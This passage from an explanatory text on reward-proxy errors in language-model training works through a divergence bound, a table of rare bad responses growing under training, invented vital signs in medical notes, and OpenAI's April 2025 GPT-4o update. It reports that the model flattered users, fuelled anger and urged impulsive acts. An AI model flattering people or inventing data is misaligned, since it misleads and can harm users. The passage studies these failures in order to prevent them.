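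The theorem says that the policies trained on the proxy and on the true score will differ by at most δ up to time T if the misjudged responses have a starting probability of no more than

$$\frac{2\,\delta}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}.$$

Δ is the largest error in the score, and B is the length of the longest vector that the model uses to represent a response. With Δ = 2, B = 1 and δ = 1%, the limit at T = 1 is about one in two million, and each further unit of time makes it 22,000 times smaller. The starting probability of 1% in the earlier example is far above this limit, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover that example.

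Applying the logit formula to that example shows what happens in between. This calculation leaves out the KL penalty.

| Training time | 0 | 10 | 26 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 1% | 1.2% | 2% | 16% | 60% | 89% |

The bad responses stay below 2% for nearly half the time they take to reach 60%, and a developer who stopped training during that period would conclude that the error was harmless. If the bad responses started at 0.1%, they would take about nine times as long to reach 60%. Starting at 0.1% offers much less protection at the end of training, where raising β from 5 to 7.3 is enough to produce the same 60%.

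The medical notes showed a similar pattern. After 32 updates, only 0.5% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, whether the labels came from the starting model or the envelope. A difference between the two appeared at 64 updates. Real models may learn rare errors faster than this calculation suggests, because their responses share features. For example, a model that learns to report genuine vital signs more often may also invent them more often.

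### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a proxy going wrong in a commercial chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

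OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. The candid reply wins by 0.64 to 0.55 if ratings have 30% of the weight, but the flattering reply wins by 0.65 to 0.60 if they have 50%, and training would then push the model towards flattery.

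OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI didn't publish measurements of each change's separate effect, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The checks before release failed in different ways:

- The standard test sets gave generally good results, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
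- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. These tests relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were likely to reward the same agreeableness that training on ratings had encouraged.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The testers' unease was the only check that correctly indicated a problem, and the only one that didn't produce a number.

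Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback before a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would bring its training closer to the hindsight ratings of RLHS, but with real users instead of simulated outcomes.
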